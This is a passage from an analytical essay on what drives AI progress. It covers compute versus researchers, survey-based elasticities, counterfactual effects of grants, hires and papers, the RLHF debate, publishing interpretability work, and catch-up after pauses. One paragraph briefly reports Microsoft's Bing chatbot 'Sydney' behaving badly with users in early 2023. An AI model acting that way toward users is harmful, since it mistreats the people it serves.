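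For smaller models, by contrast, shared progress and company effects contributed about equally to a 50-fold fall in the compute that major developers needed to reach a low fixed score. Private advantages therefore seem to matter more for making models that need little compute than for making the best ones.

However, a company effect includes any lasting advantage, such as better engineers or data, whether or not the company has kept its method secret. Microsoft has described how it trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Nvidia, which also has a high score, makes some of its small models by cutting down and retraining larger ones, and the compute figures leave out what was used to train the larger models.

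The estimates are least certain for the companies that disclose the least. OpenAI's multiple is about 10, but the reported standard error gives a range from 0.2 to about 550, so the study doesn't show whether OpenAI's methods were better or worse than a small developer's. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which brought one of the largest recent gains from a new method. Compute probably dominated progress up to GPT-4.5, but private methods may have mattered more since then.

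The shared gains also seem to have stopped growing before the end of the period. The effect was 0.70 for models from October 2023 to June 2024, slightly higher than for later models. Less publication by the leading labs could explain this, but so could chance, because both estimates have wide margins of error.

Efficiency also varied greatly among models from the same company. After adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Developers may have specialised some models for the test, but part of the variation suggests that even a lab with all its own secrets can't reliably repeat its best results.

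### What departing employees take with them

A researcher who changes employers can bring knowledge that no paper contains, such as which settings make a large run fail. Tom Brown, lead author of the GPT-3 paper, was one of several OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic in 2021. By the end of that year, the new company had trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. It also had plenty of money, so the founders' experience was not the only reason for its speed.

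Epoch AI points out that researchers' moves between organisations don't consistently favour groups with less compute. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, but many others have moved from universities to frontier labs. A rich lab can therefore learn what academics know by hiring them, while few universities can hire someone who knows how a frontier lab trains its models.

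The law only partly helps companies slow these leaks. California, where many of the leading labs are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Britain sometimes does, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year. Trade secret law applies in both places. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. Courts can punish someone for taking documents, but it is much harder for them to stop people from using what they remember.

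Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) studied Michigan, which accidentally began to allow noncompete contracts in 1985. Inventors there then changed jobs about 8% less often than before, relative to inventors in other states that didn't allow them. If the effect is similar in AI, enforcing these contracts would only slightly reduce how often knowledge leaks through researchers changing jobs, although a year's wait before joining a competitor would also make what each researcher knows less useful.

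The number of people who know a secret has a much larger effect. Suppose 5% of a lab's researchers leave for rivals each year, and each of them passes on what they know. A method that 50 people know has about an even chance of staying secret for three months, and an 8% chance of staying secret for a year. If ten people know it, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 60%. But then the lab's other researchers can't build on the method, and some may use scarce chips to rediscover it.

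## What researchers say limits their work

Researchers notice shortages that spending figures don't record, such as an unfilled post, a dataset they can't get or an experiment delayed a week for lack of chips. Two organisations surveyed them about these limits in the summer of 2022, and the answers seem to conflict. In one survey, researchers ranked people as more important than compute, while in the other they thought more expensive hardware would have slowed AI progress far more than halving the number of researchers.

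### What American researchers wanted for their own projects

CSET ran the first survey to find out whether researchers shared policymakers' concern about access to chips. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) lists 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, plus 3,894 people in technical AI jobs found through LinkedIn profiles. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate below 2% if everyone on the list was invited.

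Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government. Most replied in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The results therefore mostly describe American academics before the boom in large language models. They are weak evidence about frontier labs and may no longer hold for universities.

Respondents said what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. In total, 52% would hire more researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would get more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

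This question comes close to asking what the binding constraint is, because it is about extra money rather than past success. But a project's budget often doesn't pay for its chips. In the survey, 82% of academics used machines at their own institution, and 46% used nothing else. When a professor has free access to a university cluster, their answer shows what the project lacks once the university has supplied the chips, but not how the university should divide its own money between chips and staff.

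The researchers also reported that, over the previous two years, they had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Compute mattered more once a project was under way, and 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough. A shortage of compute seems to shrink projects more often than it stops them. A researcher can usually test a method on a smaller model, but a study of medical scans can't go ahead without them.

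Asked about their most significant project, 90% of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These figures probably exaggerate the importance of talent, because almost any research needs some specialised skill, but a project can depend on compute without needing a large amount of it. Respondents may also like to credit their best work to skill.

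Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Academics had spent less on compute for their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of chip-hours. Their computing power may still have differed, because a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. Academics more often said that their need for compute had outgrown their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a shortage of compute would limit what they could contribute over the next decade.

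The clearer divide was between heavy and light users of compute. Those who had used the most chip-hours worried most about future access, and heavy users at universities worried most of all. Heavy users also changed their plans more often for lack of compute and, according to CSET, more often made compute their first purchase. This may be because large experiments leave researchers short of chips more often, or because people who think compute matters choose that kind of work. Gelles and colleagues warn that if a government offered compute to everyone, heavy users might take most of it.

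Since 2022, more academics have probably run short of compute, as heavy users do, because many have switched to foundation models, although most of that work doesn't involve training one from scratch. Demand for programmers may have fallen, since AI agents now write much of the code. Both changes would make researchers more likely to say that compute limits their work.

### What researchers said about the past decade

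The second survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), covered people who published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2021. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 of them and received 738 responses, or 17%. Each person answered a random selection of the questions.

One set of questions asked people how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected over the past decade if conditions had been different. The median answer was 25% less with half the research effort, 35% less with half the funding, and 50% less with either half the work on training datasets or half as much progress in algorithms. It was 60% less if the price of computing hardware had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold.

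The 60% can't be compared directly with the 25%, because the hardware question involves a larger change. Suppose a given amount of computing power cost $20,000 at the start. It would cost $1,000 after a twentyfold fall and $4,000 after a fivefold fall. After the smaller fall, a lab with a fixed budget could buy only a quarter as much computing power as after the larger one, whereas the researcher question is about halving the input.

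### Converting the answers to elasticities

Elasticities put the answers on one scale. If an input's elasticity is constant, multiplying the input by some factor multiplies progress by that factor raised to the power of the elasticity. Taking logarithms gives:

elasticity = ln(share of progress that remains) / ln(share of the input that remains)

For researchers, half the input leaves 75% of the progress:

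ln(0.75) / ln(0.5) = −0.288 / −0.693 = 0.42

For funding, half the input leaves 65%:

ln(0.65) / ln(0.5) = −0.431 / −0.693 = 0.62

For hardware, a quarter of the input leaves 40%:

ln(0.40) / ln(0.25) = −0.916 / −1.386 = 0.66

By these estimates, 1% more researchers would have led to about 0.42% more progress, and 1% more computing power per dollar to about 0.66% more. Two halvings of the computing power that a dollar buys would have left 40% of the progress, so one halving would have reduced progress by 37%, compared with 25% for researchers and 35% for funding.

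AI Impacts had asked the same question six years earlier, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The table converts the answers from both years:

| Input | Less progress, 2016 | Elasticity, 2016 | Less progress, 2022 | Elasticity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort (halved) | 30% | 0.51 | 25% | 0.42 |
| Hardware per dollar (quartered) | 50% | 0.50 | 60% | 0.66 |
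| Work on datasets (halved) | 40% | 0.74 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Funding (halved) | 40% | 0.74 | 35% | 0.62 |
| Progress in algorithms (halved) | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |

Hardware had the largest raw figure in 2022, but its elasticity is lower than that of datasets or algorithms. Algorithms don't really belong in the ranking, because the only way to buy better ones is to pay for the researchers and compute that produce them. The high figure for datasets agrees with the CSET survey, in which researchers often gave up projects because they lacked data.

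In 2016, researchers and hardware were level. By 2022, hardware was ahead, which would make sense after several years of success with much larger models. But only 59 to 71 people answered each part in 2016, so the difference could be due to chance.

To find the binding constraint, elasticities also have to be compared with spending on each input. The 2022 elasticities for researchers and hardware are in a ratio of about 39 to 61, and OpenAI's reported research spending in 2024 was 41% salaries and 59% compute. If the whole field had divided its money that way, an extra dollar spent on researchers would have achieved about as much as one spent on hardware, and neither would have been the constraint. This is only an illustration, since few groups in the 2010s had budgets like OpenAI's.

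### Why the elasticities are approximate

The largest uncertainty is about timing. In the researcher question, the input is halved for the whole decade, whereas in the hardware question, both histories start at the same price and the gap reaches fourfold only at the end. If the gap widened steadily, it would have been twofold halfway through.

A respondent who took this into account and still expected 60% less progress must have thought compute very important. If each year's progress depends on that year's compute, and progress was otherwise steady, the elasticity is about 1.6 instead of 0.66, which would make hardware far more important than any other input. If most of the decade's progress came near the end, when the gap was widest, the elasticity is between those two values.

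The answers also depend on how each person measures progress, which AI Impacts deliberately left open. Two people could both believe that all progress comes from cheaper hardware and still answer differently. If one thinks progress is proportional to the computing power a dollar buys, a quarter as much computing power means 75% less progress. If the other counts each doubling of computing power as an equal step, a fivefold fall in price gives 2.3 steps instead of the 4.3 from a twentyfold fall, which is 46% less progress. The conversion would give them elasticities of 1.0 and 0.45.

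The 2016 questionnaire included worked examples, which may have influenced the answers. AI Impacts told respondents to write 75 for hardware if they thought progress was proportional to computing power per dollar, and 50 for researchers if they thought it was proportional to the number of researchers. Each part also mentioned 20% as a possible answer.

The answers don't fit together perfectly either. Halving both researchers and hardware per dollar should leave 0.75 × 0.63, or 47%, of the progress, a loss of 53%. But the median estimate for halving funding, which pays for both, was a loss of only 35%. The respondents may have been right, because a funding cut would probably lower pay too, so the number of researchers would fall by less than half. But different people answered each part, so the gap could also reflect different ideas of progress.

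### The later rounds

AI Impacts repeated the question in October 2023 in a much larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It received responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, a response rate of 15%. Respondents again thought that slower falls in hardware costs would have reduced progress the most. They thought that halving research effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least.

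The answers varied widely for every input. Grace and colleagues plot the answers but don't list the medians, so the results can't be converted as precisely as the earlier ones. They argue that the fairly even results count against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. The hardware question still described a larger change than the others, so a fair comparison would make the results more even, unless respondents took the timing of the price gap into account.

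In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues drop this argument from their account of the question. They still warn that unexpectedly many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood what they had to estimate. A few such answers have little effect on a median but could badly distort an average.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces a further round, held in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions are almost identical every year, so this round probably included the one about inputs. The announcement doesn't mention the answers, which would be the first from this series to reflect a full year of competition between labs with models like GPT-4.

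### Why the two surveys seem to disagree

The difference between the samples explains little, because CSET's own respondents gave both kinds of answer. When Gelles and colleagues asked them about AI as a whole instead of their own projects, they put compute first for the past decade. The table shows the percentage who strongly agreed that progress had come from each factor, or would come from it:

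| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

The same group therefore believed that compute had driven the field and that they should spend any additional money of their own on people. These beliefs are compatible, just as the hypothetical lab with 100 chips owed all its past growth to chips but now needed another engineer.

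Losing a researcher also matters more to a project than to the field. Suppose two groups are working on the same idea, and one loses the only student who can write the code. Its project stops, but the other group may publish the result a few months later. The first group's professor would say talent was the constraint, while someone looking back over ten years would hardly notice the loss.

The surveys also used different measures of talent. The 90% who credited their success to talent were rating specialised knowledge and skill. AI Impacts asked about having half as many researchers *of the same quality*, so its low elasticity describes the number of researchers. A field can depend heavily on skilled people and still lose only a quarter of its progress with half as many of them, if many would have worked on the same ideas.

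CSET's respondents expected compute to matter less and algorithms to matter more over the next decade. Frontier labs have since spent heavily on compute, though their spending doesn't show which of the two has contributed more to progress. A 2022 survey was also a poor way to learn what would limit research after ChatGPT.

### What researchers can't see from their own work

People notice shortages that their colleagues don't share, and tend to overlook resources that everyone has. Suppose an experiment costs $1,000 in chips and would have cost $20,000 ten years earlier. A researcher who has never paid the old price may give little thought to cheap hardware and complain about hiring instead. Free software and public datasets are easy to overlook for the same reason. Asking researchers about a single project will therefore miss much of what the field depends on, even when they answer honestly.

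Researchers also adapt to shortages until they stop noticing them. One of CSET's respondents wanted more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This makes it hard to interpret the 43% who had never rejected a project for lack of compute. Some had all the chips they needed, while others may never have considered a project that needed more. Academics who have moved to topics that need few chips could truthfully report no shortage, even though a shortage was part of why they moved.

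The people a constraint affects most may be missing from the survey. Someone who gave up on machine learning because they couldn't get chips or a visa will not have written recent papers. An academic who joined a company to get more compute will be counted with industry. Grace and colleagues also found that in 2023 industry researchers were only 61% as common in a sample of people who answered the AI Impacts survey as in a sample of those who didn't. The opinions of researchers at frontier labs therefore have little weight in either survey.

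The wording of a survey question can change the answers a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would be 50% likely to outperform people at every task, and asked others for the probability of this happening by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's a wait of 34. AI Impacts has not tested the question about inputs in this way. Asking how much *more* progress twice as many researchers would have made might produce a different elasticity.

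Researchers also answer differently when someone else is paying. Gelles and colleagues asked what the government could usefully provide and let respondents choose several options. Grants received 325 votes, compute 268, data 238 and technical staff 148. Compute was well ahead of staff, although respondents had preferred hiring when they imagined spending their own budgets. Researchers may not trust a government to choose their colleagues, but they can use its chips for almost anything. Choosing free compute also required no trade-off, so the votes don't show that compute is the best use of the money.

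Labs and universities could check researchers' answers against their own records. Compute is probably the tighter limit if experiments wait for days but researchers read every result within the hour, while labour probably is if chips sit idle and results go unread. When researchers can use chips free of charge, a long queue is weaker evidence of a compute shortage, because it may be full of experiments that nobody would pay to run.

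## Estimating what one grant, hire or paper changes

A funder who knows that researchers are scarce still doesn't know what one more researcher will achieve. Some of the people a grant pays for would have done similar work anyway, and another group may be about to make the same discovery. The counterfactual effect of a grant, hire or paper is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. No one can observe the second of these, but anyone can make a rough estimate in five steps:

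1. Measure the input added, as a percentage of what the field or lab already has.
2. Subtract the part that others would have supplied anyway.
3. Multiply by the input's elasticity to get the percentage increase in the pace of progress.
4. Multiply by the number of days the extra input lasts to get a lead in days.
5. Estimate how long the lead lasts.

The lead is how much earlier the field reaches a given level of algorithmic efficiency than it otherwise would have.

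### A grant for more researchers

Suppose a grant adds 1% to the field's research labour for a year. The 2022 survey by AI Impacts implies a labour elasticity of about 0.4, so progress speeds up by 0.4%. After 365 days, the field is about 1.5 days ahead of where it would have been. If half the people hired would have done this research anyway, the grant adds only 0.5% and the lead is 0.7 days.

The second step is usually the hardest, because a funder can't easily see how much other research its money crowds out. If the supply of researchers has a wage elasticity of 0.5, a 1% rise in spending on them increases their number by only a third of a percent, which gives a lead of half a day.

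### How quickly the lead shrinks

In the Jones equation, Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ, the return to research is λ / (1 − φ). Cunningham and colleagues put this return at 1, because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If the effort exponent λ is also 1, φ must be 0 and the equation becomes:

Ȧ = θ × F

A given amount of effort then adds the same amount to efficiency, however good the algorithms already are.

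Once the grant ends, the field has the same effort as it would have had without the grant, so efficiency rises by the same amount in both cases and the gap between them stays the same size. But efficiency triples every year, so after a year the gap is a third as large in percentage terms. Because each day of progress is a fixed percentage increase in efficiency, the lead in days also falls to a third. The lead halves in ln(2) / ln(3) years, or about 7.6 months.

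For other values of φ and λ, the lead shrinks at a rate of (1 − φ) times the growth rate of efficiency. When efficiency grows steadily, this equals λ times the growth rate of effort, so:

time to halve = ln(2) / (λ × growth rate of effort)

If λ is 1, the lead halves in the time it takes the field's effort to double. The disputed estimates of algorithmic progress therefore make no direct difference to how long a lead lasts. What matters is how fast effort grows, how much extra effort achieves, and whether better models help with research:

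| Assumptions | Time for a lead to halve |
|---|---|
| Effort triples every year and λ is 1 | 7.6 months |
| Effort grows 2.2-fold a year, because the number of researchers grows more slowly | 10.5 months |
| Effort triples but λ is 0.5 | 15 months |
| Effort triples, λ is 1, and better models add to research effort | 17 months |

The last row uses the feedback of 0.56 implied by the fourfold productivity gain Anthropic's staff reported. This feedback offsets 56% of the shrinkage. If it were above 1, the lead would grow, and even a small grant would have a lasting effect.

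The figure of 1.5 days leaves out the shrinking of the lead during the grant year. If efficiency starts at 1 and rises to 3, an extra 0.4% of the rise is 0.008. That is 0.27% of the final level, or about 0.9 days of progress. A year later, the lead is down to 0.3 days.

This model is somewhat at odds with the survey that supplied its elasticity. According to the model, halving the field's research effort for ten years would leave its algorithms only 7.6 months behind, a loss of 6% of the decade's doublings. The survey's respondents expected that halving only the number of researchers would reduce progress by 25%. They may have measured progress by the total rise in efficiency instead of by the number of doublings. If they meant doublings, they believe a change in effort has much longer-lasting effects than the model implies.

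### One hire

In a field of 10,000 equally good researchers, one more adds 0.01% to research labour. With the same elasticity, a year of that person's work puts the field about 21 minutes ahead. Someone ten times as productive would put it three and a half hours ahead. In a lab with 500 researchers, a year of work by one more researcher of average ability would put the lab about seven hours ahead.

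These figures apply only if the person would otherwise have left the field. An average researcher who moves from a rival lab and becomes 20% more productive adds only about four minutes a year, even if her new employer gains seven hours.

If a lab hadn't hired a particular researcher, it would probably have filled the post with someone else. If the second-best candidate is 90% as productive, the lab gains only a tenth of what the hire seems to bring. The second-best candidate then takes another job that would have gone to a third person, and so on. How much research labour the field gains depends largely on whether this chain ends with someone entering or staying in the field who otherwise wouldn't have.

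### A paper published six months early

Suppose a paper describes a training method worth 5% of a year's progress, and a rival would have found the method six months later. When groups adopt the method, the field moves about 18 days ahead of where it would have been without the paper. That lead lasts six months, until the rival would have found the method anyway.

The paper's remaining effect is any follow-on work that researchers did sooner because they had it. If a tenth of the field's research used the method and went 20% faster as a result, the whole field's pace rose by 2%. Over six months, that puts the field nearly four days ahead, and this lead then fades as the lead from a grant does.

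The date of the rival's discovery is uncertain, and a small chance of a very long delay can account for much of the average delay. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone else would take six months to find the method, a 30% chance that they would take two years, and a 10% chance that they would take ten. The average delay is 1.9 years, and more than half of it comes from the 10% chance. In practice, better methods would probably replace this one within ten years. Even so, an author who considers only the most likely delay will underestimate the paper's average effect.

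### How often discoveries happen twice

The history of science gives some idea of how long a rival might take to make the same discovery. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, and do not depend on any one inventor. *Progression of the Inevitable* says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Some gaps were very short. For example, chemists independently liquefied oxygen twice within about a month.

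INSEAD Knowledge reports that critics attacked the list for not defining what counts as the same idea. The list credits the steamboat to five inventors, whose boats differed. Counting different inventions as the same one makes discoveries look more inevitable than they are.

According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people would make them independently. In his view, discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. One of his arguments, as Brooke summarises it, was that scientists hurry to publish because they expect someone else to get there first. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) added that other scholars had independently reached the same hypothesis over several centuries.

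Merton thought individual scientists still make a difference, because a genius could do the work of many lesser scientists and so speed up progress. Even when a discovery is bound to be made again, that can take decades. Henry Cavendish, one of Merton's examples, left many of his results unpublished. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published one of them, a law of electric force, about 12 years after Cavendish found it. Georg Ohm published another, a law of electrical resistance, after about 46 years.

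Merton's own collection of 264 multiples shows the same range. In about a fifth, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart, so a six-month lead is short by comparison.

The collection also allows a rough estimate of how likely someone else would be to make a given discovery. Suppose every possible discovery has the same average number of finders, and chance determines how many people find each one. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the ratio of triple to double discoveries is a third of the average. Merton counted 179 doubles and 51 triples, so the average is about 0.85 finders per discovery. At that average, when one person makes a discovery, there is a 57% chance that at least one other person would also have made it.

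This is far from inevitable, but the estimate could be too high or too low. Historians are more likely to notice a double discovery when the discoverers quarrel over it, which makes double discoveries look too common. But many scientists drop a project when someone else publishes first, and their near-discoveries go unrecorded.

Newer evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers deposit the shapes of proteins in a shared database before they publish. In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the deposit dates to find teams that had worked on the same structure without knowing each other's results. The losing teams were only about 2.5% less likely to publish, though their papers received about 20% fewer citations. Without the winner, the structure would usually have been published only slightly later, because another team had nearly finished. The winner's paper also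 prevented little duplicated work, since the losing team had already done most of it.

Hill and Stein found in a second study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), that teams finished the most promising structures faster but did the work less carefully. A result that arrives a few months early because of a race may therefore be worse than the one it replaces, which would partly offset the gain in time.

The evidence from machine learning is mostly individual cases. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted their paper on the variational autoencoder, a model that can generate images, in December 2013. A team at DeepMind posted essentially the same idea four weeks later. The conference ICLR tells its reviewers not to penalise authors for failing to compare their work with papers from the previous few months, which suggests that near-simultaneous work is common. Machine learning researchers have the same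 published methods, similar chips and the same benchmarks, so the gaps between independent discoveries are probably shorter than in Merton's collection. But these cases may make duplication look more common than it is, because coincidences are easy to remember and no one can list the methods that only one group would have found.

### Did learning from human feedback speed up AI?

Researchers trying to make AI safer sometimes develop techniques that also make it more useful. The dispute over one of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shows how much an estimate depends on what would have happened otherwise. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

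Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought researchers needed a basic method before they could tackle harder safety problems. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he made what he calls a wild guess that his work there, including early training of language models, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent. He thought this might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days.

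A critic who replied to the post thought the effect was far larger. Their disagreement comes from different causal assumptions:

| Question | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| Would others have developed RLHF? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Not clearly: the only other such lab using it was Anthropic, with many of the same people |
| Would something else have worked? | Yes, training on good example conversations works nearly as well | No, such examples are harder to produce and give less control |
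| Why did ChatGPT succeed? | It was easy to use, and people hadn't noticed how good the models had become | Mostly because of RLHF |
| How much sooner will advanced AI arrive because of ChatGPT's release? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

They even disagreed about what one person, John Schulman, would have done. Christiano, who believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, thought Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway, because he wanted to make useful products. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI.

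The critic first equated ChatGPT's effect with $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, which Christiano called unreasonable. The critic turned out to be counting total AI investment, which was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that total by 2% to 5%.

With the survey's funding elasticity of 0.62, the five steps imply that such an increase, 2% to 5% for one year, would bring progress forward by about 5 to 11 days. This is close to Christiano's own estimate of less than a week. The critic believed that this money was aimed more directly at general AI and would speed it up three to five times as much as other AI investment, which would raise the figure to about two to eight weeks. The critic's own estimate is higher still because it includes later investment and a small chance that ChatGPT greatly intensified the race between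 companies.

Both ranges are sensitive to the assumed total investment. Another commenter guessed that the major companies would invest only about $50 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, worth about six weeks. Crowding out would lower the estimate.

The evidence on substitutes for RLHF is weak. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. But OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models, and some people count the first method as a form of RLHF. If it is, its success doesn't show that AI would have developed as quickly without RLHF research.

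The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved badly with users in early 2023. The critic believed Microsoft had trained it with the next-best technique, in which case RLHF made the difference between a product that companies could sell and one they couldn't. Others answered that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Still, the example shows that average scores can miss what makes a technique valuable, because a company may care more about preventing a few terrible answers than about getting slightly better ones.

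Another objection was that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's safety work achieved nothing either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal in science. He is right, but the same counterfactual has to apply to both the benefits and the harms. If RLHF arrived a year early, companies got a better product a year early, and safety researchers got a year's start on the problems it leaves unsolved. The work did more good than harm only if safety researchers made better use of that year than companies did.

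Estimates like these also don't have to add up to 100%. Christiano thought the critic's method would attribute far more to the various causes of AI investment than the total at stake. A commenter pointed out that if a company needs both of its founders, each can truthfully claim the whole company as a counterfactual effect. Funders who add up such claims will count the same progress more than once.

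### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study how trained models work internally. Their findings could help people detect dangerous behaviour, but could also suggest better designs. In April 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that researchers should keep a finding private if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He suggested sharing it within a network of people who had promised not to use it that way. The same month, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommended deciding case by case, showing riskier work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

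People who favour secrecy assume that capability researchers will use the findings and would not soon discover them on their own. They also assume that a private network can do safety research nearly as well as an open field. People who favour publication assume that most findings do little for capabilities, and that outsiders contribute a lot to safety when they can read and check the work.

Capability researchers have used at least one interpretability finding. Anthropic's interpretability team had described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that continue patterns from earlier in a text. In 2022 the designers of H3, an alternative to the Transformer, used a small task based on this finding to see what earlier alternatives lacked. But interpretability can't be credited with all of H3's benefits, because the designers also used other tests and built on years of separate research.

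Secrecy can also gain very little time. In September 2023 a small team showed that sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the concepts inside a model, worked on language models. Anthropic published a similar result less than three weeks later, so keeping the first paper secret would have delayed the idea by only that long, and publishing it first did little for safety. Secrecy and publication both matter most for findings that no one else is close to making, and authors are poorly placed to know which those are.

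### Catching up after a slowdown

Christiano gives another reason not to avoid useful safety research. He argues that slowing AI now would lead to faster progress later, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then scale up quickly from a lower level of spending. He thinks this catch-up would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. He would also prefer training runs to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion when transformative AI arrives, presumably because a developer already spending that much can't suddenly scale up as far.

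The model used for the grant supports part of this claim. If a lead shrinks because each discovery matters less as efficiency grows, a delay shrinks for the same reason. Suppose the whole field stops improving its algorithms for six months and then starts again. How much it recovers depends on whether its staff and chips keep growing in the meantime:

| Growth of research effort during the pause | Delay at restart | One year later | Two years later |
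|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 1.7 months | 0.5 months |
| Half the normal rate | 6 months | 3.9 months | 3.3 months |
| None | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

In the first row, the field restarts with 1.7 times the effort it had before the pause and the same algorithms. It improves 1.7 times as fast as usual at first and makes up most of the lost time. In the last row, the field does everything six months later.

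A real pause would probably fall between these cases. Chip factories would keep filling existing orders for a while, but investors might not place new ones if labs had no new models to sell. The model also assumes that extra people and chips can make up for lost time, which is false if each experiment depends on the result of the last, or if people need months of practice with one generation of models before they can improve the next.

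Chips can accumulate even while algorithms keep improving. If labs stop large training runs but the world's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the stock is 1.8 times as large after six months. A lab could then start with a larger run than was possible before. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would therefore allow that size to jump sharply when the agreement ended, unless it also limited chip purchases.

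Ideas can accumulate too. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A has no effect while T stays at 100. If T then doubles too, capability rises to 40,000, compared with 20,000 if the algorithms had not improved. Under these assumptions, a freeze on compute would stop capability from growing while it lasted, but researchers could accumulate methods to use once it ended.

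The accumulation argument therefore shows that a pause can delay AI by less than its own length, but a pause may still be useful. If a six-month pause gives safety researchers six months with existing models, they keep what they learn even if capabilities later catch up. Faster progress afterwards could still do serious harm if safety work can't keep up with it. One commenter replied to Christiano that people could also decide not to rush after the pause. Whether they would depends on politics and competition, which the model leaves out.

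### What the 2026 training pauses can show

Some frontier labs paused part of their training in 2026, but these pauses were too small to test the catch-up claim with public data. A two-week delay amounts to about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well within the margin of error for a single model, which is about three points in either direction.

The catch-up would be even harder to see, because the model predicts that after two weeks of normal growth in effort, the lab's algorithms would improve only about 4% faster than usual. Release dates wouldn't help much either, since a company can postpone a product without slowing its research, or shorten its testing to make up for a late start.

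A partial pause also reduces research by less than it seems to. A lab that stops one kind of training can give the chips to other experiments or to customers, and its researchers can analyse old results. Such a pause mostly shows how easily the lab can reassign its resources. And labs choose when to pause. If a lab stops because a model has behaved dangerously, the repairs might have slowed it down even without a formal pause. Comparing the lab with its rivals doesn't isolate the effect of the pause, because they may be reacting to the same incident or gaining its customers.

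Internal records would be more useful. A lab could compare the number of experiments it ran each week, and how much they improved training efficiency, before, during and after the pause. If projects that lost their chips returned to their planned schedules within a few months, that would be evidence of catch-up. If they remained behind schedule by the full length of the pause, the delay was lasting, at least for that lab. Finding out what happens when the whole field stops would take a much longer pause by every leading lab.
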